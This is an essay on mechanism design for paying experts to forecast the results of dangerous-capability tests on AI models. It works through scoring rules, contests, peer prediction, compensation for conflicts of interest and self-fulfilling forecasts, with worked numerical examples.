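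Lu, Xu and colleagues tested this on reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Replacing a human review with one by GPT-4 lowered the average score by 2.9 points, or 5.4 when the language model also saw the paper's abstract. These differences are small compared with the variation between reviews. The score differences roughly followed a bell curve, which implies that the human review scored higher in only about 56% of comparisons without the abstract and 64% with it. The proof that honesty is the best strategy also assumes that the language model's predictions are nearly accurate and that the other reviewer is honest and careful. Current models are far better than those in the test, but they can also write far better reviews for an expert who does not want to do the work.

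The most systematic comparison of scoring methods is *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested them on seven sets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The researchers altered the texts by removing every other sentence, adding filler, and making claims more hedged or more extreme. Grades given directly by language models agreed best with human ratings but were vulnerable to manipulation.

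The method that resisted manipulation best breaks the true report into separate statements and asks a language model whether the candidate text supports each one. The score is the share of statements supported, minus the share supported in a report on an unrelated task. An expert's forecast that supported two of the three statements in the evaluators' report and none in a report on another test would score about 0.67. A forecast full of remarks that fit any test would support a similar share of both reports and score close to zero.

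Xu and colleagues count it as a failure if hedging a text raises its score. This makes sense for a review of a finished paper, but "the model may fall for a decoy" can be an honest forecast. Organisers should therefore use a language model only to judge which descriptions match the results, and pay experts only for the probabilities they attach to their descriptions. Matching errors can still give experts a reason to misreport those probabilities. If the judge misses a fifth of true matches, an expert who thinks the model has a 0.05 probability of falling for the decoy does best by reporting about 0.04. Organisers can estimate the error rate beforehand by running the judge on old evaluation reports with descriptions that are reworded, padded, deliberately vague or contain planted instructions.

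## Rewarding several experts, with or without a published result

A single $10,000 prize for the best forecast among 20 experts gives them a reason to misreport, even if the organisers rank them with a strictly proper scoring rule. Organisers may still prefer it to splitting the money into 20 small payments, because one large prize attracts more attention and is easier to administer.

### A prize for the best score

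Suppose two experts forecast whether the model in the 40-task test will reach the threshold. The first believes the probability is 0.30 and expects the second to report 0.10. If the first expert honestly reports 0.30, they score better only if the model reaches the threshold, so they expect to win with probability 0.30. If they report 0.05 instead, they win whenever the model falls short, which they think has a probability of 0.70. The first expert therefore has the best chance of winning by reporting a lower probability than the second, despite being more worried about the model.

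Witkowski et al. give a similar example and also describe a real case. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results, held on the data-science competition site Kaggle. He modelled the games and the other contestants' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

A contest that picks its winner without randomness cannot always make an honest report strictly better than every false one. It has only a finite number of ways to respond to an expert's report, while the expert can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do as well as honest ones.

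Including many questions in a contest does not always make experts roughly honest, though many people assume it does. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the best forecaster may have a reason to make their reports less extreme, however many questions there are.

Suppose that each question has a true probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, that only one expert knows which, and that all the others report 0.5. With ten questions and the quadratic rule, an informed expert who reports honestly loses if at least four questions resolve the less likely way, which happens 12% of the time. An informed expert who hedges by reporting 0.35 and 0.65 loses only if at least five do, which happens 3% of the time. With 30 questions, the expert loses 2.6% of the time by being honest and 0.3% by hedging. Hedging lowers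 the expert's average score but also makes it less variable, which helps someone who is already well ahead.

In Monroe and colleagues' example, with at least 32 questions and true probabilities of 0.1 or 0.9, the informed expert does better by reporting 0.3 or 0.7 than by reporting anything close to those probabilities. The result assumes that the other experts report almost honestly.

Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will report forecasts close to what they believe when each thinks they have a realistic chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the results. These conditions are hard to meet in a long contest, because the better forecaster eventually pulls ahead.

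### A lottery weighted by accuracy

Witkowski et al. designed the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), a contest that keeps the single prize but draws the winner at random. For one question and n experts, it has four steps.

1. The organisers start each expert with a chance of 1/n.
2. They score each forecast with a strictly proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as 1 minus the squared error.
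3. They subtract the average score of the other experts from each expert's own score, divide the difference by n, and add it to that expert's chance.
4. They draw the winner using these chances.

The chances always add up to 1 and none can be negative. For the two experts in the example, they are as follows.

| Result | Score for reporting 0.30 | Score for reporting 0.10 | Chance for 0.30 | Chance for 0.10 |
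|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reaches the threshold | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Model falls short | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The expert who believes 0.30 and reports it has an overall chance of 0.30 × 0.66 + 0.70 × 0.46 = 0.52. Reporting 0.05 would lower this to 0.49.

An expert cannot change the scores subtracted from their own, so honest reporting is still strictly best, even for an expert who thinks the others know more. As under the binarized scoring rule, attitudes to risk make no difference. A more accurate expert always has a better chance of winning than a less accurate one.

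Giving each expert a chance of winning proportional to their score would fail in the same way as skill scores. The expert who believes the probability is 0.30 would do best by reporting about 0.34.

The drawback of ELF is luck. No expert's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. With 20 experts, someone who was certain of the right answer would win only 10% of the time, even if the other 19 were all certain of a wrong one. Adding questions doesn't raise this limit, because ELF averages the chances over all the questions.

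A second version runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate expert becomes almost certain to win. But the proof that experts do best by reporting honestly assumes they believe the result of one question gives no information about the others. Experts are unlikely to believe this about 40 tasks attempted by the same model, since early successes would make most of them expect more successes.

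### Scoring experts against their most accurate peers

Ordinary contests depend on luck too, because an unlikely result can make a good forecast look bad. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an event that happens despite a true probability of 0.05. An expert who reported 0.06 was almost exactly right, yet has a squared error of 0.88.

WOMAC stands for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd". To score an expert on one question, the organisers use results from other questions to find the most accurate of the other experts. They average those experts' forecasts for the question and take the squared difference between that average and the expert's own forecast. If the average in the example were 0.04, the expert's squared error would be only 0.0004. The expert with the lowest total error wins, without a lottery.

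Srinivasan and colleagues tested this on two sets of past forecasts, one with 1,683 people and 50 questions and the other with 304 people and 58 questions. They repeatedly scored people on some of the questions and checked how well those scores predicted errors on ten others. WOMAC scores predicted these errors better than ordinary scores did. The best standard for comparison was the average forecast of roughly the top 5% of forecasters.

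These data cannot show whether people would report honestly under WOMAC, and the theory does not settle the question either. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is each expert's best choice if the others are honest (an equilibrium), but only for an ideal contest that scores forecasts against the true probabilities, which nobody knows in practice.

WOMAC is also a poor fit for a small panel. The top 5% of 20 experts is one person, and a single evaluation may not have enough separate questions to identify that person. More seriously, if only one expert sees why a model will succeed, WOMAC will penalise them for disagreeing with the others even after the model succeeds.

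### Separate payments, competitive scores and markets

Organisers can avoid these problems by paying each expert up to $500 based on their own score, but they may then pay many experts for the same information.

Competitive scoring removes this cost for the organisers because the payments always add up to zero. Marc Kilgour and Yigal Gerchak proposed in 2004 that each expert should receive their own score minus the average of the others' scores. Using the earlier quadratic payments, the expert who reported 0.30 would receive $160 from the expert who reported 0.10 if the model reached the threshold, and would pay that expert $40 if it fell short. However, experts who expect to score below average have no financial reason to take part.

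Competitive scores also discourage experts from sharing what they know, because anything that improves another expert's forecast lowers their own payment. According to Sempere and Lawsen, the organisers of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes had to require at least three comments from each participant after the first round. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they now commented less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, because they had realised it was better not to share. Experts can even gain by opening fake accounts and entering bad forecasts, which lowers the average they have to beat. Organisers of a closed panel can prevent fake accounts by checking identities.

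A market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced in 2003, pays experts for improving a shared forecast. The organisers publish a starting probability, and experts take turns changing it. Each expert receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. As with ELF, an expert who reports only once can't influence the score that is subtracted, so they do best by reporting honestly.

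Suppose the organisers start the forecast at 0.50 and pay each expert $100 times the change in logarithmic score. One expert lowers the forecast to 0.30 and the next lowers it to 0.10. If the model falls short of the threshold, the organisers pay them $34 and $25. If it reaches the threshold, the experts owe $51 and $110.

When all the payments are added up, the scores of the intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the organisers pay only the difference between the final forecast's score and the starting forecast's score. If the starting forecast is 0.50, this total cannot exceed $100 × ln 2, or $69, however many experts take part. With four ranges that each start at 0.25, the limit is $100 × ln 4, or $139. An extreme starting forecast is riskier for the organisers. If they start with a probability of 0.05 that the model will reach the threshold, and it does, they could lose $300.

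| | Separate payments | Competitive scores | Market scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' maximum cost in these examples | $500 per expert | $0 | $69 in total |
| Can experts owe money? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do experts need to see each other's forecasts? | No | No | Yes |

Organisers sometimes avoid debts by running a market with play money and giving a prize to whoever ends up with the most. This has the same problems as a prize for the best score. Witkowski et al. note that a lottery would avoid these problems if each trader's chance of winning were proportional to their final balance. For a panel of specialists, separate payments are usually better, because few specialists will risk their own money and the organisers want them to explain their reasoning.

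### Why an expert might hold information back

An expert who can change a market forecast more than once may gain by keeping quiet at first. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* illustrates this with signals that all miss the true value by the same unknown amount, each equally likely to be too high or too low. For the 40-task test, the signals could be leaked estimates of the number of tasks solved. Anyone who sees estimates of 18 and 26 can work out that the true number is 22, but one estimate alone is not enough.

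Suppose an expert privately receives one estimate on Sunday, everyone sees a second on Monday, the expert privately receives a third on Tuesday, and the evaluators announce the result on Wednesday. If the expert reveals the first estimate on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that Monday's will differ from it, in which case everyone will know the answer and the expert will have no information left to sell. If the expert waits, there is a 75% chance that the three estimates will include both a high one and a low one, in which case the expert can be the first to announce the answer, on Tuesday.

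Experts gain by waiting to report when their pieces of information are worth more together than separately. Under the logarithmic rule, they do best by reporting everything immediately if their signals are independent conditional on the result. Under the quadratic rule, however, an expert who can report twice never does best by being honest both times when signals are normally distributed.

Organisers can counter this by reducing payments over time, as in the scheme mentioned earlier. If payments shrink fast enough, experts do best by reporting honestly and promptly, unless the result completely determines how their signals are related, as in the example of the leaked estimates. Organisers could also pay every expert the score of the final market forecast, but experts who contributed nothing would then be paid as much as the rest.

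A panel can avoid the problem more easily by collecting sealed forecasts from everyone at once. If experts may revise their forecasts during the test, the organisers should keep the revisions hidden from the other experts until the test ends.

### When only a few people may know the result

All these methods need a result, but some results are too dangerous to publish, such as which steps in making a pathogen can be explained by a model. If someone trustworthy knows the result, they can score the forecasts without publishing it. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) recommends scoring against the truth whenever possible, because each expert's best report then does not depend on what the others do.

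The holder of the result could be a government testing institute or an auditor independent of the developer and the experts. The holder would receive the sealed forecasts, calculate the scores and tell the organisers how much to pay. This is simpler than any method of comparing experts with each other, as long as the experts trust the holder and the payments do not reveal the result.

Payments can reveal an unpublished result. Under the earlier quadratic payments, an expert who reported 0.30 receives $255 if the model reached the threshold and $455 if it did not, so they can infer the result from the amount. Paying in chances to win a prize hides the result only partly. An expert who believes the probability is 0.30 should lower their estimate to 0.19 if they win and raise it to 0.70 if they lose. The holder can hide more by secretly choosing one of many questions and basing the lottery on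 that question alone.

A similar approach works for questions that are too expensive to test in full. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still makes honest reporting the best strategy if there is only some chance that anyone will check the answer. Organisers could ask 20 questions, then test and score two chosen at random. But the incentive to report honestly shrinks as the chance of a check falls. For an expert who believes 0.30, the expected loss from reporting 0.60 would fall from $45 per question to $4.50, unless the organisers increased the payments tenfold.

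### Asking what other experts will answer

If a developer never releases a model without safeguards, no test can settle whether such a release would have given attackers serious help. Peer prediction methods reward each expert based on the other experts' answers instead of the result. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of these methods and found that many are proven to reward honesty, but that the experimental evidence is sparse and weak.

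The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, asks each expert two questions. The first is their own answer, and the second is what share of the other experts will give each answer. The main payment rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the panel predicted. It is the logarithm of

actual share giving the answer / average predicted share,

where the average is geometric. A second payment rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

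Suppose 8 of 20 experts answer "yes", a share of 0.40, while the average predictions were 0.25 for "yes" and 0.74 for "no". Each "yes" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and each "no" scores ln(0.60/0.74) = −0.21. Experts who believe the answer is "yes" should take their own conclusion as a sign that others have reached it too. They therefore expect "yes" to be more common than the panel as a whole predicts, so they expect to score best by answering "yes".

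This argument assumes that the panel is large, that everyone else is honest, and that the experts started with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have seen since. Specialists who have disagreed about AI for years do not fit that description. When the assumptions fail, the payments can be erratic. In a study of energy prices that Lehmann reviews, experts who predicted that the oil price in Australia would rise by 11–25% or by more than 50% would have received high scores, while those who predicted a rise of 26–50% would have received a negative score.

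In most experiments on the truth serum, researchers do not explain the method to participants and only tell them that honest answers earn the most. This often works. In one experiment, people who had to donate real money gave 44% of their earnings. People who were only asked how much they would donate said 77%, or 47% if they had also been told that honesty earned the most. Lehmann warns that this statement may be false, because honesty earns the most only if the other participants are honest and the method's assumptions hold. Experts who discover this may stop trusting the organisers.

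### When everyone gives the same empty answer

The simplest form of peer prediction pays two experts if their answers match. Suppose honest experts would agree on 80% of yes-or-no questions and each expert earns $10 per match. They would each earn an average of $8 per question by being honest, but $10 if both always answered "no". An expert with unusual knowledge also has a reason to withhold it, since the other expert is unlikely to give the answer it supports.

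More elaborate methods can have the same weakness. In an experiment that Lehmann describes, participants played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and could see what each combination of answers would earn. They soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and were less honest than participants who received a flat fee. The experiment's design favoured the flat fee, however, because coordination was easy and answering honestly took no effort.

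In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed correcting for matches that would occur anyway. Their method pays experts when their answers to the same question match but charges them when their answers to two different questions match. If half of the honest answers are "yes", honest experts match on different questions half the time. On average, they receive $8 and are charged $5, so they earn $3. Experts who always answer "no" match every time in both comparisons, so the charge cancels the payment and they earn nothing. A later method called Correlated Agreement extends this idea to questions with more than two answers.

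These methods still fail if experts can coordinate on answers that vary by question. If they agree to answer "yes" to odd-numbered questions and "no" to even-numbered ones, their answers always match on the same question but only half the time on different ones, so they earn $5. Organisers can make this harder by giving each expert the questions in a different order and keeping the experts apart. Lehmann concludes that no method prevents collusion completely.

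### Correcting for other experts' mistakes

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) uses another expert's answer as an unreliable substitute for the truth and adjusts the payment for that answer's error rate. Experts only have to report probabilities. To score one expert, the organisers pick another at random and turn that expert's probability into a "yes" or "no" by a weighted draw, so a forecast of 0.30 becomes a "yes" 30% of the time.

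Let S₁ be what a proper rule would pay if the true answer were "yes" and S₀ what it would pay if it were "no". Let a be the chance that the substitute says "no" when the truth is "yes", and b the chance that it says "yes" when the truth is "no". The payments are

- ((1 − b)S₁ − aS₀) / (1 − a − b) if the substitute says "yes"
- ((1 − a)S₀ − bS₁) / (1 − a − b) if it says "no"

Under the quadratic rule, an expert who reports 0.30 should receive $255 if the truth is "yes" and $455 if it is "no". If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the expert instead receives $155 when the substitute is "yes" and $488 when it is "no". These payments average 0.7 × $155 + 0.3 × $488, or $255, if the truth is "yes", and $455 if it is "no". The substitute's errors cancel on average, so honesty is best for the same reason as under the ordinary rule.

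Individual payments can still be far from fair. With these error rates, an expert who reports 0.01 owes $235 whenever the substitute says "yes".

The organisers estimate the error rates from how often experts agree. Suppose the true answer is "yes" for 30% of the questions, one randomly chosen expert says "yes" 28% of the time, two both say it 15.4% of the time, and three all say it 10.4% of the time. From the last three figures, the organisers can work out the share of true "yes" answers and both error rates, provided they know whether most true answers are "yes" or "no". Otherwise, they could not tell an honest panel from one in which everyone reverses their answers.

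If the other experts' answers contain no information, a and b add up to 1 and the method pays nothing, so experts cannot profit by all saying "no". If the answers do contain information, honesty is best even when some of the other experts lie. But the method requires many similar, unrelated questions, and experts whose errors are independent. Experts who have all read the same misleading test report will make the same mistakes, and the organisers will underestimate how often the experts are wrong.

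Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of past forecasts and trivia answers. In nine, its scores correlated above 0.8 with quadratic scores based on the true answers. The next best method, which compares each expert with an adjusted average of the others, achieved this in at most six. Each set had at least 50 questions, many more than most panels will have about what would have happened without safeguards. The forecasts and trivia answers already existed, so the tests show that the method can identify accurate forecasters but not that it makes people honest.

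### Predicting another team's forecast

Reciprocal scoring needs fewer questions. The organisers divide experts into teams at random, ask each team to predict the other's median forecast, and pay more for closer predictions. If each team expects the other to work hard and look for the truth, its best strategy is to do the same.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, and each person made ten forecasts. They paid one group under a proper scoring rule and another for predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with excellent track records. Both groups were more accurate than the third, which had neither incentive, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from each other's.

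This was an easier case than two equal teams, as Lehmann points out. Participants probably thought the superforecasters knew more than they did, so predicting their forecasts was much like predicting the truth. But an expert who knows something the other team does not may believe the probability is 0.30 and expect the other team's median to be 0.10. That expert does best by saying 0.10. The organisers would then lose the information they most need, so they should ask for the expert's own forecast as a separate question.

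Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend this pairing for questions that will take years to resolve. Teams predict both the event and each other's forecasts, and can learn within days how well they predicted the other team. They warn that organisers must prevent collusion and lazy guessing, and that teams may agree because they share a misconception.

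Choice-matching links an unanswerable question to one the organisers can check. For example, experts could say whether the model would have helped attackers without safeguards, and also forecast the result of the 40-task test. Each expert's payment would depend partly on the score of their own forecast and partly on the average score of those who gave the same answer about attackers. This gives experts a reason to state their view honestly if they believe that people who share it make better forecasts. But they may not see the connection. In a trial in Warsaw that linked support for solar panels to donations for reforestation, only 54% of participants expected the two to rise together, and 25% expected the opposite.

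Rewarding experts by comparing their answers with each other's can still encourage effort. In one experiment, participants could do extra unpaid work to get a clue about which of two boxes was correct. They did so most often when betting on the true answer, less often when their payment depended on other participants' answers, and least often when they had no incentive. But Lehmann does not yet recommend these methods for practical use. For a small panel, a fee for written analysis, followed by an unpaid forecast and a prediction of the other experts' median, is easier to explain and leaves experts no payment to manipulate.

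## When an expert has a stake in the result or can influence it

Payment rules usually assume that experts care only about the payment, that the evaluators will run the test whatever the experts forecast, and that a forecast cannot change the result. A developer's employee may violate all three assumptions. They may want the company to skip a test, their forecast may persuade it to do so, and they may help run the test.

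### Adjusting the payment for an outside interest

Suppose the developer will run the 40-task test regardless and will also order a two-month uplift study if an employee puts the probability of reaching the threshold at 0.20 or higher. The study would delay the model's release and cost the employee a $2,000 bonus. The employee believes the probability is 0.30. Under the quadratic payment of up to $500, reporting 0.19 lowers their expected payment by only $6 and saves the bonus.

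Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes a "compensation rule" for such cases, which is an ordinary proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision that follows. Here, the organisers would deduct $2,000 whenever the forecast is below 0.20.

| Report | Expected forecast payment | Bonus | Deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $395 | $0 | $0 | $395 |
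| 0.19 | $389 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $389 |

Boutilier proves that any rule making honesty the best strategy for such an expert must have this form. The organisers can even keep the cutoff secret, as long as they promise to deduct whatever the employee gains from the final decision.

An employee who honestly reports a low probability would owe the organisers at least $1,500, and might refuse to take part. The organisers can avoid this by adding $2,000 to every payment, so that the employee receives the extra money only if the study goes ahead. In general, to ensure that no expert gains by refusing to forecast, organisers must be ready to pay as much as the largest difference the decision could make to the expert. They can afford to match a $2,000 bonus, but not the millions that an executive's shares could lose. Boutilier advises decision-makers to choose experts who want the same decisions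 as they do, experts whose stake is comparatively small, or people they can require to forecast.

The method also needs a good estimate of the stake. If the bonus is really $2,100 and the organisers deduct $2,000, the employee still gains $100 by preventing the study. Under the $500 rule, that $100 is enough to make an employee with any belief from 0.20 to almost 0.65 report just under 0.20. To limit such misreports to beliefs within 0.05 of the cutoff, the organisers would have to raise the maximum quadratic payment to $40,000.

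Boutilier suggests making the scoring curve bend most sharply near the cutoff, which costs less. A V-shaped rule with its point at 0.20 would give the same protection with a top prize of $1,600. The remaining misreports would do little harm, because a developer that has chosen its cutoff well is almost indifferent between the two decisions near the cutoff.

Keeping the cutoff secret is a poor substitute for compensation. If the employee thinks the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each 0.01 they take off their forecast raises their expected bonus by $20. They would do best by reporting 0, which lowers their expected forecast payments by $45 but raises their expected bonus by $600.

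Compensation works best when a contract states the stake in dollars. Experts who estimate their own losses have a reason to exaggerate them, and nobody can reliably put a dollar value on a campaigner's wish for stricter rules. In those cases, organisers should base the decision on other people's forecasts.

### When forecasts decide which test goes ahead

Experts can also profit from steering a decision that they don't otherwise care about. Suppose the developer can run only one of two tests, the 40-task test or a biology test. The developer asks an expert how likely the model is to reach the threshold on each, and runs the test with the higher forecast. The expert believes the probabilities are 0.30 for the 40-task test and 0.05 for the biology test.

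If the expert is honest, the developer runs the 40-task test and the expert expects to earn $395. If the expert falsely reports 0.04 for that test, the developer runs the biology test instead, and the expert expects to earn $476 because the biology result is easier to predict. Since the developer never runs the more worrying 40-task test, the organisers can't score the false forecast.

Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, show how to remove this incentive. The developer gives every candidate test a nonzero probability of being run and draws one at random. The organisers then divide the expert's payment by the probability of the chosen test, so the payment is multiplied by 5 if that probability was 0.2 and by 1.25 if it was 0.8.

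The proof is short. Let A be the payment the expert would expect under the ordinary rule for the test with a probability of 0.8, and B the payment for the other. The expert's overall expected payment is

0.8 × A/0.8 + 0.2 × B/0.2 = A + B.

The probabilities cancel, so the expert expects the same total payment as if the developer ran both tests, and gains nothing by changing which test the developer is more likely to run. In the example, an honest expert expects $871, and reporting 0.04 for the 40-task test lowers this by $34.

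The method becomes expensive when a test is unlikely to go ahead. Organisers must either make very large payments occasionally or shrink all payments and so weaken the incentive to be honest.

| Chance of the less favoured test | Largest payment, if ordinary payments go up to $500 | Expected loss from reporting 0.04, if no payment may exceed $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1,000 | $16.90 |
| 0.2 | $2,500 | $6.76 |
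| 0.01 | $50,000 | $0.34 |

The developer also has to sometimes run the test it considers less useful. After seeing forecasts of 0.30 and 0.05, it will be tempted to ignore a draw that selects the biology test. Experts who expect it to ignore the draw have the same reason to misreport as before, so someone outside the company should make the draw.

Randomisation also works when the alternative is to run no test. If the developer skipped the 40-task test after every forecast below 0.05, a forecast of 0.04 would never be scored. The developer could instead run the test after a randomly chosen fifth of such forecasts and multiply those scores by five. The organisers would still have to compensate separately for any personal interest the expert has in skipping the test.

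Without randomisation, no rule can make honesty strictly best for every candidate test, because a forecast for a test that will certainly not be run cannot affect the expert's expected payment. Organisers can still obtain an honest forecast for the chosen test if the developer always picks the test with the highest forecast probability. They can score that forecast with the quadratic formula that Chandak and colleagues used for single best guesses. An honest expert then expects a score of p² from a test with probability p, so they want the developer to run the test with the highest p.

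A developer may instead prefer the test with the least certain result, the one with a probability closest to 0.5. No similar rule exists for that choice. Chen and Kash cite a proof by Othman and Sandholm that such rules require the decision to switch only where the tests' probabilities are equal. This developer would also be indifferent between tests at 0.30 and 0.70, because both are equally far from 0.5.

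Markets make steering harder to prevent. Hanson proposed "decision markets", in which traders forecast what would happen under each option and the decision-maker uses the prices to choose. A trader who earns money by correcting a test's price wants the developer to choose that test, even if another would be more useful. Othman and Sandholm proved that such a market cannot guarantee honest trading if the decision-maker always chooses the option with the highest probability.

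For most evaluations, organisers can avoid the problem by choosing the tests before they collect any paid forecasts. If they need advice on the choice, they can ask a separate group of experts.

### Paying for a recommendation

Organisers may want an expert to recommend a test without leaving it to chance whether they follow the advice. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a decision-maker who always follows the recommendation, and show that the expert's payment should work like shares in the project's success.

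Suppose reviewers will rate the usefulness of the chosen test from 0 to 10, and the organisers sell the expert shares that each pay $1 per point. The first share costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. An expert who recommends a test with an expected rating of 6 will buy about 600 shares, stopping when the price reaches $6, and expects a profit of about $1,800. If they recommended a test with an expected rating of 3, they would buy about 300 shares and expect a profit of about $450. The expert therefore expects to earn more by recommending the test they think will be rated higher, and the number of shares they buy reveals the rating they expect.

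The quadratic formula that gives an honest expert an expected payment of p² is a special case. An expert who reports x in effect pays x² for 2x shares, each worth 1 if the model reaches the threshold.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if payments always favour recommending the best test, they can strictly reward honest forecasts of that test's expected value, but not of anything else about its result. Suppose the best test is equally likely to end in any of four ranges, while a useless test will certainly end in the lowest. Under a quadratic scoring rule that gives a perfect forecast 1, an honest forecast scores 0.25 for the best test and 1 for the useless one. Adding a reward for detailed forecasts would therefore push the expert towards the useless test.

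The same research warns against letting several experts "short-sell" the shares (bet that the project will go badly), because an expert who had done so would profit by recommending a poor test.

| | Randomised choice | Payment for a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What the organisers learn | Probabilities for every candidate test | The best test and its expected value |
| How often the developer runs its preferred test | Sometimes | Always |
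| What the organisers need | A draw that nobody can override | An agreed measure of the test's value |

The main obstacle for dangerous-capability evaluations is choosing a measure of value. A company could use its own shares for an ordinary business decision, but if a dangerous result would delay a release, paying experts in those shares could lead them to recommend tests that the model is unlikely to do well on. Ratings by independent reviewers avoid this problem, provided the reviewers give credit to good tests that find no dangerous capability. An expert who bought 600 shares tied to the rating would lose about $1,800 if it were 0, so the organisers would need to sell fewer shares or add a fixed fee.

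### Forecasts that change the result

A published forecast can affect the test. If experts give the model a high chance of reaching the threshold, the evaluators may spend longer improving its scaffolding, making success more likely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts of this kind and calls one a "fixed point" if it matches what the expert believes after making it.

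Suppose the expert thinks that the probability of reaching the threshold will be 0.24 plus a fifth of whatever they forecast. The only forecast that would match the resulting probability is 0.30, because 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.30. But under the quadratic rule, the expert maximizes their expected payment by reporting about 0.233, which makes the real probability about 0.287. The lower forecast leads the evaluators to try less hard, which makes reaching the threshold less likely and the result easier to predict. The expert gains only $1.33 over forecasting 0.30, but the developer gets an inaccurate forecast and a weaker test.

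The convex curve G that describes every proper rule shows how large the error will be. If the expert reports x and then believes q, their expected score is G(x) + (q − x)G′(x). Let α be the influence of the forecast, meaning how much q rises for each unit that x rises. The score is highest where

x − q = α × G′(x)/G″(x).

The error therefore equals the forecast's influence times the curve's slope, divided by the curve's bend. For the quadratic rule, the slope divided by the bend is x − 0.5, so the error in the example is 0.2 × (0.233 − 0.5), or about −0.053.

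Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when there are two possible results, organisers can make the error as small as they like if they know a limit on the forecast's influence. Their method uses a curve whose slope and bend grow exponentially. If G(x) = e²⁰ˣ, for instance, the slope is always a twentieth of the bend, and the error in the example falls to 0.01.

The drawback of this rule is that its incentives are very uneven. A small misreport that costs an expert one cent when their belief is 0.1 would cost about $89,000 when it is 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees high accuracy has a similar problem, and that the stakes become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks.

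With three or more possible results, no rule, even an impractical one, can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast has only a small influence on the result, the smallest error that organisers can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

The rough explanation is geometric. With three results, the possible forecasts form a triangle and G is a bowl above it. Along a contour line, the bowl's bend equals its slope divided by the radius of the contour's curve. The slope can be small compared with the bend in every direction only if that radius is small on every contour. But contours get larger as they spread across the triangle, so some must curve more gently.

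Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts with five possible results under the quadratic rule. Across 948 randomly generated cases, the average Euclidean distance between the best report and the expert's belief was 0.10. The models were simple and assumed that a forecast's influence was linear, so this figure is weak evidence of how far a real panel's reports would stray from its beliefs.

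Some forecasts have several fixed points, meaning that any of several probabilities would prove accurate if announced. In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all prove accurate, but with different consequences for the bank. Similarly, a forecast that evaluators will find a model dangerous could fulfil itself if the evaluators read it before judging ambiguous evidence. A scoring rule that rewards accuracy cannot make the expert choose the forecast with the best consequences.

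Reducing each expert's influence works better than changing the rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that prices in a prediction market come close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight. Averaging a panel's forecasts can have a similar benefit. If 20 experts submit forecasts and the evaluators see only the average, each expert's influence falls from 0.2 to 0.01. In the example, the best report would then be within about 0.002 of the expert's belief.

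### Sealed forecasts and people who run the test

Forecasts cannot influence the result if nobody who runs or grades the test can see them. The organisers should therefore seal the forecasts until the evaluators have declared the result. Locking the forecasts against changes isn't enough, since evaluators can still read them.

Sealing the forecasts conflicts with using them to plan a test or prepare security measures. The organisers can give the panel's average to the security team and keep it from the evaluators, but a sudden tightening of security could still reveal roughly what the experts think. If the experts have ideas for better scaffolding, the organisers should collect those ideas and settle the test's design before asking for the paid forecasts.

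A sealed forecast can still influence an expert who helps to run the test, because they know what they wrote. An expert who honestly reports a 0.30 probability that the model will reach the threshold will receive $200 more if it falls short. They could secure the extra $200 by giving the model poor scaffolding.

Chen and Kash summarise work by Shi, Conitzer and Guo on scoring rules that do not reward this kind of interference, such as an employee delaying a product launch after forecasting its date. For the 40-task test, organisers could add $500 to every payment if the model reaches the threshold. Experts would still do best by reporting honestly, because their reports do not affect the bonus. Nobody would gain by weakening the test. But the expert who reported 0.30 would earn $300 more if the model reached the threshold, so might grade doubtful answers too generously.

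A simpler option is to keep anyone who runs or grades the test off the paid panel. The panel would lose some of the best-informed forecasters, but the organisers can ask these people for unpaid forecasts and record them separately. Even without payment, they may want to be proved right, so independent graders should check doubtful cases.

### Outside bets on AI models

An expert who bets on the result elsewhere can undo all these precautions. Suppose an expert owns 10,000 shares that each pay $1 if the model falls short of the threshold. The expert believes the model has a 0.30 chance of reaching the threshold but reports 0.05. If publishing that forecast raises the share price by 10 cents, they can sell their shares for an extra $1,000, while the false report lowers their expected payment from the organisers by only $31. If they can influence the test, they can affect whether their shares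 pay the full $10,000 or nothing.

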